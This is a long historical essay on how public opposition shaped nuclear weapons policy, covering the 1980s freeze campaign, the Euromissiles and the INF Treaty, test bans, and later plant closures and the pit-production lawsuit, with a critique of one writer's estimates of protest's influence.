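Applied literally, the scheme explains little about weapons, because it classifies whole countries and so treats American reactors and American submarines alike. Kitschelt cautioned in a note that one of his variables mattered for most economic and social policy but not for every field. The scheme becomes useful if one assesses how open and capable the government was in each program separately, which Kitschelt did not do. For weapons, the American government looks much like France's. It owned the sites, hired the builders, paid from taxes and kept the important documents secret, so it could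 carry out what it decided. Outsiders had no license hearing and got little help from the courts.

French reactors are the best evidence that this arrangement matters, because they were civilian and still hard to stop. A state-owned utility built them with state backing, and a centralized administration approved them. When the Socialist government of the 1980s allowed local referendums on nuclear projects, regional bodies could overrule the results. France now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Civilian purpose alone did not make a program vulnerable. In the United States, much of the vulnerability came from private money and divided authority. France also had a strategic reason to persist, though, because it had little oil or gas of its own.

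If American weapons belong in the same category as French reactors, Kitschelt's reasoning predicts confrontation and few gains. The camp at Greenham Common and the boats at Bangor fit the predicted confrontation, but the nuclear freeze campaign worked largely through ballots and Congress, because Congress was open to it. Kitschelt's reasoning also suggests that any gains should come as budget cuts, limits on the number of weapons or negotiations, and seldom because a single project failed to get permission.

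In later comparisons, institutions are one cause among several. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compares 18 industrial democracies before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. How far movements changed nuclear programs depended on institutions, public opinion, splits among political leaders and whether the movement's goal was feasible. The combination of factors that mattered varied with the goal. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of opinion, protest and Green parties in Western Europe, concludes that neither hostile opinion nor large protests were enough to change policy.

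Splits among leaders matter even more for weapons, because opponents have few other ways to influence policy. In *How to Save the World*, a history of citizen campaigns on nuclear arms, Meyer writes that experts inside and outside government handle weapons policy most of the time, with little public involvement. Large movements tend to form when those experts disagree and the losing side appeals to the public. Opponents of a weapon therefore generally had to wait for a dispute in Washington, whereas opponents of a reactor could count on a hearing whenever a utility applied for a license, even if the experts were united.

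## What did the nuclear freeze campaign win, and what did it fail to win?

Experts in Washington split over nuclear weapons at the end of the 1970s. President Carter had signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range missiles and bombers, but it stalled in the Senate, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended its chances of ratification. Many of the treaty's leading critics belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger. By November 1981, 32 of the committee's members, including Ronald Reagan, had joined the new administration, according to an essay by the historian Lawrence Wittner in Boston Review. Supporters of arms control had lost the argument inside the government, and the nuclear freeze campaign gave them an audience among the public.

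The campaign never got a freeze, but it pushed Reagan to change how he talked about nuclear war and to make an offer to the Soviet Union sooner than he wanted. It also helped persuade Congress to buy only a quarter of the MX missiles once planned. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the treaties that followed.

### From a proposal to a national vote

By late 1979, American peace groups were asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. That December, Randall Forsberg, an American defense analyst who had worked at SIPRI in Stockholm, told a meeting of activists that most Americans would agree with them if the demand also applied to the Soviet Union. She wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which her institute and three pacifist and religious organizations published in April 1980.

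The proposed halt covered nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Forsberg considered the two arsenals roughly equal, so neither side would fall behind by stopping. According to Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, she also argued that each country could check on the other with satellites and other means it already had, and that a complete halt would be easier to verify than the complicated limits in the SALT agreements.

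Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. Activists in western Massachusetts skipped ahead and put a freeze question on the ballot in November 1980. It passed in 59 of 62 towns. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it carried 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan won the same day.

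Much of the campaign's support then came in reaction to the Reagan administration. In October 1981 the president said that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe, and the press obtained a secret directive about prevailing in a long one. Some of the support for a freeze was probably also discontent with the economy. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, points out that Reagan's first budget plan would have raised defense spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986 while cutting 83 social programs. Unemployment reached 10.8 percent at the end of 1982. The organizers of the biggest rally encouraged the connection between the freeze and the economy with the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs".

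Nearly a million people came to that rally, in New York on June 12, 1982, making it the country's largest political demonstration up to then, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one legislative chamber in each of 23 states had endorsed a freeze.

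In the fall of 1982, about a quarter of the American electorate voted on a nuclear freeze. Santese gives the campaign's own count as 11.6 million in favor and 7.9 million against, or about 60 percent support. The measure passed in all but Arizona of the ten states where it was on the ballot.

Polls showed more support for the freeze than the ballots did. Wittner cites five polls from 1983 that averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed, almost the same as in 1982. But in California, where both sides ran television advertisements, the freeze won by only 52 to 48 percent. In a *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60 percent of respondents favored a freeze, although 43 percent had never heard of the campaign. Many Americans evidently liked the idea as soon as they heard it described, and some may have changed their minds after hearing the arguments against it.

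### The votes in Congress

Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in the House of Representatives in February 1982, and Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced one in the Senate a month later. Forsberg had wanted an immediate halt, but the nonbinding resolution asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one.

| Date | Who voted on a freeze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | 62 towns in western Massachusetts | Passed in 59 |
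| March 1982 | 180 Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 |
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Failed, 202 to 204 |
| September and November 1982 | Ten states | Passed in nine |
| November 1982 | District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties | Passed in the District and in 34 others |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| Autumn 1983 | Senate | Failed |

The House came to support the freeze between 1982 and 1983 partly because the Democrats gained seats in the midterm elections. Members also made the resolution much easier to support by adding qualifications, which lengthened it from 16 lines to 152. Representative Leon Panetta told his colleagues that a hawk or a dove could read anything into it. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, calls the final version practically devoid of meaning. Cortright, who took part in the movement, still thinks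 the vote helped, because newspapers reported that the House had endorsed a freeze and because the White House had fought so hard to prevent it.

Later in the same month as the House vote, Congress approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Maar takes this as evidence that many members supported the freeze only in words. The nonbinding resolution, on which the campaign had spent more than a year of lobbying, let them please the campaign without giving up any weapon. The Republican-majority Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

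### The White House campaign against the freeze

Until the end of 1981, officials in Washington worried more about protesters in Europe than at home. The Kennedy–Hatfield resolution changed that. The White House set up a group to oppose the freeze, with members from the Defense and State Departments, the CIA and other agencies. Robert McFarlane, who chaired it, later told Wittner that he had ordered everyone present, and their deputies, to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. In each city they had to speak at a college, to a civic group, on drivetime radio and on another talk show. The effort lasted about a year.

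Maar found the internal memos in Reagan's presidential library. One official, Red Cavaney, advised colleagues in April 1982 not to ridicule supporters of the freeze, because their beliefs might have deep moral roots and it would be very hard to neutralize the movement entirely. Another, James Cicconi, wanted the administration to use the word "freeze" for its own proposals. An anonymous memo that circulated in December suggested that Reagan stress his opposition to abortion to divide the Catholic bishops, who were drafting a letter against the arms race. Peterson thinks the administration's main political method was to use such issues to split religious supporters from secular activists.

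Reagan tried both sympathizing with the protesters and attacking them. In April 1982 he said of people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In November he said that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and the CIA had no evidence of Soviet control, and an FBI report released in March 1983 supported the chairman.

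The countercampaign failed to stop nearly all the local and state measures, but it probably made the difference in the House in August 1982, when the margin was two votes. It also led the administration to make a real concession. On May 9, 1982, Reagan proposed START, talks on reducing long-range weapons, although he had wanted to finish his military buildup first and negotiate from a stronger position. Santese concludes from the interdepartmental group's records that public pressure in some ways forced him to make the offer early. These records are better evidence of influence than later recollections because officials wrote them while they were deciding what to do.

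### "Star Wars" and the 1984 election

On March 23, 1983, a week after the House began its second freeze debate, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program to develop a shield against incoming missiles. Critics called it "Star Wars". Reagan said it could free the world from the threat of nuclear war, a goal the freeze campaign shared. Unlike a freeze, it did not require the United States to stop building nuclear weapons.

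Maar believes the campaign may never have recovered from this. Some of Reagan's allies had hoped for that result. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that missile defense would be a "uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. The letter doesn't prove that Reagan had the same motive, and Maar accepts that missile defense appealed to him because he disliked nuclear weapons.

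If SDI hurt the movement, it did so slowly. The House passed the freeze resolution about six weeks after the speech, by a margin of 129 votes, and support in polls held up through the year. But Reagan could now present himself as someone who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so voters had less reason to see the freeze as the only alternative to an arms race. The campaign also suffered when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made it harder to win support for any agreement with Moscow, and when news organizations covered the freeze far less after that year.

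In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and nominated Walter Mondale, who supported it. That summer Reagan's campaign strategist, Richard Wirthlin, still considered fear of nuclear war "a huge vulnerability" and thought Mondale had a real chance of winning. Reagan gave conciliatory speeches in January and September, received the Soviet foreign minister at the White House shortly before the vote, and won 49 of the 50 states.

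Reagan's re-election in 1984 ended any prospect of a negotiated freeze. Maar partly blames the Democrats, whose support was lukewarm, and Mondale, who never made arms control a defining issue. Randy Kehler, the campaign's coordinator, took some comfort from how much Reagan had changed since 1980. Maar and Kehler may both be right, since a more peaceable Reagan was harder to run against. Meyer finds that people also stopped turning out in earlier waves of protest against nuclear weapons once the government appeared to be dealing with the problem, whether or not it had solved it.

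The Freeze Campaign merged in 1987 with SANE, an older disarmament group from the movement against nuclear testing. The merged group later became Peace Action. Membership of the wider disarmament movement did not peak until 1986, according to Cortright, so lobbying in Congress continued for some years after the big demonstrations stopped.

### The missiles in Europe

The European movement had a more immediate target. In December 1979, NATO decided to station 572 American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to negotiate in the meantime over the SS-20 missiles that the Soviet Union was already deploying. Millions of people marched against the American missiles, which journalists called Euromissiles, and social democratic parties in several countries took the protesters' side.

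In November 1981 Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own in the same class. The Soviet government would be giving up weapons it already had in return for a promise, and several American officials expected it to refuse. Thomas Graham, then a senior official at the US arms control agency, told Wittner that the proposal was meant to make the talks fail so that deployment could proceed. Others denied this, but all agreed that European protest was a reason for the offer. One official joked to a leading British campaigner that the Americans had got the idea from the protesters' banners.

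Allied governments pressed for more. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, recalled that the more demonstrations there were, the more European defense ministers urged him to seek an agreement. West Germany told the Americans that the negotiations had to be real and "not just a show". In March 1983 Reagan set the zero option aside and proposed equal numbers of missiles on each side. The Soviet Union rejected that too.

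The first missiles arrived in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. Earlier that year, voters in West Germany and Britain had kept in office governments that accepted the missiles. The Dutch government, which feared losing a vote in parliament, put off its decision until 1985. The German journalist Josef Joffe argued in 1987 that the European movement had failed, and he had a strong case, because it had set out to stop the deployment and had not done so.

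In December 1987, months after Joffe's article appeared, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all land-based American and Soviet missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. The terms were essentially those of the zero option, extended to some shorter-range missiles. Cortright attended a conference that the German Greens held to discuss the treaty and found them glum. They had failed to keep the missiles out and were unsure whether they could claim credit for their removal.

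### Who deserves the credit?

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice president and successor, said in 1992 that the administration had ignored the "nuclear freeze crowd" and succeeded through strength. The INF Treaty gives this view some support. The United States deployed its missiles over the protesters' objections, then traded them away for the Soviet SS-20s. If the protesters had won in 1983, NATO would have had no comparable missiles to offer.

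But the Soviet Union refused to accept the zero option for more than three years after the American missiles arrived, so the deployment alone doesn't explain the treaty. The obvious change during that time was that Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He and two of his senior colleagues have denied that American military strength frightened them into disarmament. Leaders have an interest in denying such things, but given the timing, the new Soviet leadership probably played a large part.

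Wittner accepts that Gorbachev was essential but argues that the peace movement influenced him. Gorbachev met Western activists often and said that his policy had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. In early 1987 he dropped his insistence on settling SDI and the European missiles together, which had blocked a treaty. According to notes from a Soviet leadership meeting that February, he described the move as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". This is unusually direct evidence because he was speaking privately to colleagues. Still, he might have wanted to win over public opinion even without an organized movement, and he also had a weak economy and an expensive arms race to worry about.

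Wittner's argument is strongest on the American side. Reagan's officials had proposed the zero option largely to calm the public, and by 1987 they had defended it for years. George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought that backing out after Gorbachev accepted would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, disliked the zero option and later wrote that she had gone along with it hoping the Soviets would never agree. The movement had helped lead Western governments to make an offer that some of them did not want to honor.

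Reagan may not have needed much persuading. As an actor in 1945, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and Peterson believes he kept some of that hope as president. In 1983 he startled Shultz by suggesting that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The condition suggests that public pressure affected when he acted on a belief he already held.

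Peterson thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because the buildup "continued unabated" and the freeze had lost its force before the 1984 election. Wittner does overstate the result when he writes that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. The United States did stop testing, but the Air Force was still receiving new B-2 bombers in the mid-1990s. The collapse of the Soviet Union by the end of 1991 is also a simpler explanation for the end of the arms race. But it doesn't explain the INF Treaty, which both countries signed while the Soviet Union was still building weapons.

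### The freeze on Meyer's list

Meyer puts little trust in officials' memoirs and interviews, because politicians prefer to claim credit for themselves. Wittner relies heavily on both, but his witnesses are more believable than most because they often admit to pressure they had reason to play down. To judge a protest's influence more precisely, Meyer suggests tracking several parts of policy separately and looking for changes that are hard to explain without the protest. The freeze's success varied greatly from one part of policy to another.

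The freeze campaign achieved very little on nuclear doctrine. In his first reports to Congress, Weinberger called for forces that could "prevail" in a nuclear war. Officials soon stopped saying this in public, but the war plans changed much less. Reagan's 1981 directive on fighting a long nuclear war remained in force until Clinton replaced it in 1997.

Congress cut the planned MX missile force in stages from 200 missiles, carrying 2,000 warheads, to 50 in 1985, after dozens of votes. Cortright describes how lobbyists in Washington worked with local activists, who could quickly produce hundreds of calls and letters from a wavering member's district. The missile was an easy target because it was expensive and the plan for basing it had angered people in Utah and Nevada, but the freeze campaign had created much of the local network that the lobbyists used. Opponents had less success against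 other programs. The Air Force got its B-1 bombers, and the Navy kept developing a more accurate missile for its Trident submarines.

The defense budget rose to about $273 billion in 1986, roughly 70 percent more than in 1981 without adjusting for inflation, but well short of the $343 billion Reagan had planned. The federal deficit probably explains most of the shortfall, since Congress passed a law in 1985 that forced cuts across the budget. Meyer notes that military spending was still rising while the freeze movement declined.

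**Arms control.** The movement clearly affected whether the two governments talked, but its effect on what they agreed is less certain. Apart from the START offer of 1982, much of the pressure came through congressional votes on the MX missile. After the administration lost one in late 1982, moderates in Congress such as Al Gore and William Cohen offered to support some missiles if the White House took a more flexible position in the talks. McFarlane said later that to get the money "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name." Disarmament groups disliked this bargain because it used their pressure to help pay for a weapon they opposed. Cortright concedes that the talks remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power.

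Meyer warns that arms control can protect an arms race as well as restrain it. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, the number of tests rose and public interest faded. The Reagan administration's negotiations similarly made it easier for members of Congress to vote for new weapons.

The freeze campaign's clearest success was changing what Reagan said. On April 17, 1982, little more than a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution, he said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Soviet reform can't explain the change, because Gorbachev didn't take power until three years later, and neither can the American buildup, which had barely begun. Reagan and Gorbachev put the sentence in a joint statement in 1985, and the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia and China, repeated it in January 2022.

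Meyer adds culture as a sixth measure. In November 1983 nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and the White House drew up 26 ways to respond to it. Reagan saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The film and the campaign grew out of the same public fear, so it is hard to say which did more to spread the other.

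### Harrison's estimates

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked to past protests for evidence of whether people could slow the development of AI. He estimated that protest raised the probability of Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the probability of the later treaties by 5 to 15 points. For example, if the treaties would have had a 50 percent chance without protest, they had a 55 to 65 percent chance with it.

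These are rough personal judgments. Harrison says he spent two to four hours researching each case and has taken part in AI protests himself. He first defined influence as 100 percent minus the probability of the event happening without protest. One reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that this treats the event as certain once people had protested. Suppose a treaty had a 60 percent chance with or without demonstrations. Under the first definition, the demonstrators' influence would be 40 percent, although they had made no difference. Harrison accepted the objection and redefined influence as the difference between the probabilities with and without protest. Another reader still found the figures confusing, because a range such as "5–15%" looked like a probability before and after.

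The essay also contains factual mistakes. Harrison writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power, but Italy ran four power reactors and gave them up after a referendum in 1987. He also writes that Reagan first accused the protesters of being Soviet dupes and then said "I'm with you", but the conciliatory remark came about six months before the accusations. The order matters for the estimate because it shows that Reagan used hostility and sympathy together while the movement was at its strongest, rather than simply moving from one to the other. He opposed a freeze throughout his presidency, so it is unclear which event the 20 to 40 points refer to.

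Harrison's ranking is more plausible than his numbers. Records from 1982 closely link the campaign to Reagan's change of language and his first offer on long-range weapons. The treaties came years later and also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign them, so protest probably raised their chances less.

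## When has public opposition constrained military nuclear work?

The freeze campaign changed what presidents said and offered more than what the weapons complex built. Other opponents affected the work more directly. They helped move nuclear tests underground and later end them, kept missiles out of American suburbs and ranching country, and put pressure on the plants that made plutonium and warhead cores. In Sweden they helped end a bomb program. More often, though, the armed forces kept the capability they cared about by moving the work or doing it another way.

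| Case | What opponents wanted | What governments decided | Outcome for the military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, 1954–63 | An end to nuclear tests | A treaty banned all but underground tests | Relocated: 29 more years of American tests |
| Sweden's bomb, 1956–68 | No Swedish weapons | Sweden renounced them | Ended |
| Sentinel antimissile sites, 1969 | No interceptors near their homes | Nixon moved them to missile fields | Relocated, then ended in 1976 |
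| MX shelters, 1979–81 | No shelters in Utah and Nevada | Reagan dropped the shelters | Redesigned: 50 missiles in old silos |
| New Zealand's ports, 1984–87 | No nuclear ships | Parliament banned them | Relocated: the ships went elsewhere |
| Warhead plants, 1986–92 | Cleanup or closure | Hanford and Savannah River reactors and Rocky Flats shut | Ended at those plants; pit production delayed for decades |
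| Semipalatinsk, 1989–91 | Closure of the test site | Kazakhstan closed it | Relocated, then ended |
| American testing, 1992 | A complete test ban | Congress ordered a pause | Explosions ended; warhead work continued |
| New pit plants, 2021–26 | A full environmental study | A settlement restricted work at one site | Delayed at most |

### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, with about two and a half times its predicted force. Fallout fell on islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. In Japan, 32 million people signed a petition against nuclear weapons. Many Americans worried about milk because strontium-90, a radioactive fission product that behaves like calcium in the body, was passing from fallout to grass, to cows and into children's bones. From 1958, scientists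 and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure it.

The protesters wanted to end testing altogether. Wittner (2004), in *The Power of Protest*, quotes several officials who disliked the pressure but gave way to it. President Eisenhower complained that testing was "not evil" but that people had "been brought to believe that it is". He joined the Soviet Union and Britain in halting tests in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. That November, according to minutes of a White House meeting, President Kennedy doubted "that we could ever test in Nevada again for domestic political reasons". But the United States went on to set off about 800 more nuclear explosions in Nevada, nearly all underground.

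In 1963 Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, to use his meeting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to help bring about a test ban treaty. Kennedy's science adviser later gave most of the credit for the treaty to SANE and another group, Women Strike for Peace. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, gave it to "world opinion". The historian Lawrence Wittner accepts their testimony, but it probably leaves out the effect of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both leaders and given them their own reasons to want an agreement.

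The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a complete test ban, because the United States wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than Khrushchev would allow. The Partial Test Ban Treaty instead prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect them from a distance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on four conditions, to which Kennedy agreed: a vigorous program of underground tests, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better means of detecting Soviet tests.

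About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests came after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The yearly average rose from roughly 19 between 1946 and 1963 to about 24 between 1964 and 1992, although no later year matched the 96 tests of 1962. The Conversation's *How anti-nuclear movements can really make a difference* notes that the treaty dealt with the urgent danger of fallout but did not slow the arms buildup. The American stockpile grew from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to its peak in 1967. The treaty worked as a public health measure, since the strontium in milk soon declined, but it also removed the part of testing that had alarmed most people.

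### Sentinel and the MX shelters

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a network of antimissile sites (unrelated to the Sentinel missile now under development). The Army planned to put several near large cities, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and nearby residents feared an accident or an attack on the sites. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, organized some of the first opposition, and in January 1969 an angry crowd confronted Army officers at a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts.

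The new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, suspended construction about a week later. In March President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved its first sites to Montana and North Dakota, where it would protect Minuteman missiles instead of people. This addressed the complaints of suburban residents but not those of the scientists, who argued that an attacker could overwhelm the interceptors with extra warheads or decoys, and that the interceptors' explosions could blind the radars guiding them. In August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop the program.

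The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two antimissile sites, and a later protocol cut that to one. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in October 1975. The next day, the House voted to shut it down, and the Army did so within months. Meyer counts the treaty as a win for the movement, but one that peace activists could hardly boast about. Some of them had opposed antimissile systems to end the arms race, but the treaty preserved the deterrent value of offensive missiles, as other opponents had wanted.

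Ranchers in Utah and Nevada had a similar success twelve years after Boston's suburbs. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 concrete shelters in the two states' deserts. Each missile would have 23 shelters, so a Soviet attacker would need at least 23 warheads to be sure of destroying one missile carrying ten warheads. The plan would have used a lot of land and water. Ranchers, environmental groups and the Western Shoshone opposed it, and in May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church did too.

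President Reagan dropped the shelters that October, partly because of public opposition and partly because his advisers thought the Soviet Union could simply build enough warheads to hit every shelter. After Congress rejected another basing plan and cut the number of missiles, the Air Force put 50 of them into existing Minuteman silos in Wyoming, even though the supposed vulnerability of those silos had been the main argument for the shelters. Opponents therefore prevented the construction of the shelters but not the deployment of the missiles, which stayed in service until 2005.

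### New Zealand's ports

New Zealanders had campaigned against French nuclear tests in the Pacific and visits by American warships since the 1970s. In July 1984 they elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out. The following February the government refused entry to the USS *Buchanan*, a conventionally powered American destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that the ship had any aboard.

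Opponents of the Navy's magazines in Hawaii had lost in court in 1981 because of the same policy of silence. The policy didn't work in New Zealand, because the government there did not have to prove anything in court. It could turn away any ship unless it was satisfied that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, and Parliament wrote that rule into law in 1987.

After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, the United States suspended its security guarantee to the country in 1986 and used other ports. The American fleet lost a convenient stop, but the American government worried more that other allies might copy the ban. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships, mainly because of changes in the Soviet Union. An American destroyer visited New Zealand again in 2016, although the country had not changed its law.

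### How the testing stopped

In February 1989, an underground test at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet legislature, used a television appearance to call a public meeting. Thousands came and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named partly after the American test site where protesters were also demonstrating. Soviet authorities canceled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, according to Harrison.

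The last explosion at Semipalatinsk took place in October 1989, and Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, closed the site in August 1991. Harrison notes that Nazarbayev himself acknowledged the protesters' importance. Wittner overstates the movement's effect by crediting it with closing "the Soviet nuclear test sites", because Russia still keeps a second site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, ready for testing. The Soviet military held its last test there in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a moratorium a year later, when his government was close to collapse.

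Closing the site didn't settle what Kazakhstan would do with the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union. Nazarbayev suggested in 1992 that the country might remain a nuclear state for a while. He gave up the weapons by 1995, after American diplomacy and money made it easier. Harrison estimates that protest contributed only 5 to 15 percentage points to that decision. The figure is a guess, but it is sensible to rank protest below American diplomacy and money as a cause.

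In the United States, police were arresting thousands of protesters a year at the Nevada Test Site by the late 1980s. The Soviet moratorium gave the protesters' allies in Congress a better argument, since the United States would be continuing to test after its rival had stopped. A 1992 law ordered a nine-month pause in testing, allowed at most 15 further tests, mostly for safety and reliability, and prohibited testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bush disliked the restrictions, but the bill also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, and he signed it a month before the presidential election.

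President Clinton could have conducted the remaining 15 tests. Wittner writes that Clinton began to back away from his campaign promise of a test ban after taking office, and that disarmament groups and members of Congress pushed him to extend the moratorium in 1993. No president has ended it since. Of the American cases, the moratorium comes closest to what protesters had asked for, though it took them 35 years.

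The government compensated the laboratories for the testing moratorium, as it had for the test limits in 1963. This time it paid for supercomputers, a giant laser and other ways to study warheads without exploding them. The moratorium has made radically new designs harder to trust, but it has not prevented the United States from maintaining older designs or developing the W93 warhead.

### Sweden's unbuilt bomb

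Sweden began secret research on nuclear weapons in 1945, and Harrison writes that it had the capability to build them by the late 1950s. Military commanders wanted a bomb to deter a Soviet invasion. Many leaders of the governing Social Democrats leaned the same way, but the party's women's federation came out against a bomb in 1956. Writers and other public figures formed an action group to oppose it in 1958.

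Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, feared that deciding for or against building a bomb would split his party, so he postponed the decision. The government officially limited researchers to studying how to protect the country against nuclear weapons, but it read "protection" broadly enough to keep the option of a bomb open. The delay gave opponents time. Polls in 1957 had shown slightly more Swedes for a bomb than against it, but by the mid-1960s a large majority was against.

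The military case weakened in the same years. A small arsenal might draw a Soviet attack instead of deterring one, and it would have taken money from conventional forces and the welfare state. Swedish planners also came to expect that the United States would help them against the Soviet Union. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the program. Harrison puts the influence of protest at between 1 and 15 percentage points. The low end seems too low, because party opposition was a major reason for the postponement, which came before most of the military's doubts.

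### The factories close

American opponents of weapons plants had their greatest success between 1986 and 1992, although accidents and environmental law helped them more than demonstrations did. The Energy Department had long claimed the right to supervise its own waste, but in 1984 environmental groups persuaded a federal court in Tennessee that hazardous-waste law applied to the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. In 1986, after requests from citizens and journalists, the department made public about 19,000 pages of records from Hanford, which showed that the site had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s.

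The Chernobyl accident came two months after that release. Like the Chernobyl reactor, Hanford's N Reactor used graphite and had no containment dome. It made plutonium for weapons and sold its steam to a power station next door. The department shut it in January 1987 for safety work and never restarted it. The closure did little harm to the weapons program. John Herrington, the energy secretary, told Congress in 1988 that the country already had more plutonium than it needed.

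Savannah River's reactors mattered more because they supplied tritium for the warheads. Safety problems had shut all of them by the summer of 1988. The department spent heavily to restart one, ran it briefly in 1992 and then gave up. Without new tritium the arsenal would eventually have run down. But the United States was retiring thousands of warheads, and it reused their tritium until civilian reactors in Tennessee began producing more.

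Rocky Flats, 16 miles from Denver, had made nearly all American plutonium pits since the 1950s. Protesters blocked its railroad in 1978, and thousands joined hands around it in 1983, but production continued. On June 6, 1989, FBI agents and environmental investigators raided the plant to look for evidence of illegal waste handling. The Energy Department suspended pit production later that year but planned to resume it. In January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Bush canceled further production of the W88, the warhead that still needed pits from Rocky Flats. Rockwell, which had run the plant until the end of 1989, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes that March.

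The United States had once made more than 1,000 plutonium pits a year but now made almost none. In 1999 the Energy Department decided on a capacity of 20 a year at Los Alamos, according to NNSA's *Plutonium Pit Production Draft Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). Los Alamos produced only about 30 pits between 2007 and 2011. In 2011 workers there mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) links the incident to a shutdown of several years.

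The arsenal did not need replacement pits quickly. Spaulding and Asplund estimate that today's pits are roughly 37 to 48 years old. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found in 2006 that most types of pit should last at least a century, and its latest study, from 2025, found no imminent problem. Spaulding and Asplund oppose rapid production, but they acknowledge that JASON still recommends restoring the ability to make pits. The closure of Rocky Flats thus held back the manufacture of new warheads for a generation but left existing warheads usable.

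### The lawsuit over new pits

In 2018 the NNSA decided to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at Savannah River. At Savannah River it would use the shell of an unfinished plant meant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into civilian reactor fuel. Four citizens' groups, including one that represents the Gullah/Geechee communities of the southeastern coast, sued in 2021 with Tom Clements, a longtime critic of the site. They argued that the agency had never properly studied the effects of making pits at two sites at once.

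On September 30, 2024, Judge Mary Geiger Lewis agreed with the plaintiffs that the NNSA had violated NEPA, the environmental review law, because it had "neglected to properly consider the combined effects of their two-site strategy" (quoted in ABC News, *US nuclear weapon production sites violated environmental rules, federal judge decides*). This was the only one of their five claims that succeeded. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina dismissed the other four for lack of standing, which means that the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of personal injury that lets someone sue. ABC News reported that the government certified its first new pit the same week.

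Like the judges in the Trident case, Lewis found a violation but did not order construction to stop. She told the two sides to agree on a remedy. The plaintiffs wanted work at Savannah River halted during a new study, but the NNSA said this could delay production there by five years, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). In November, Lewis gave the two sides another 30 days and reminded them that her order was "mandatory, not aspirational".

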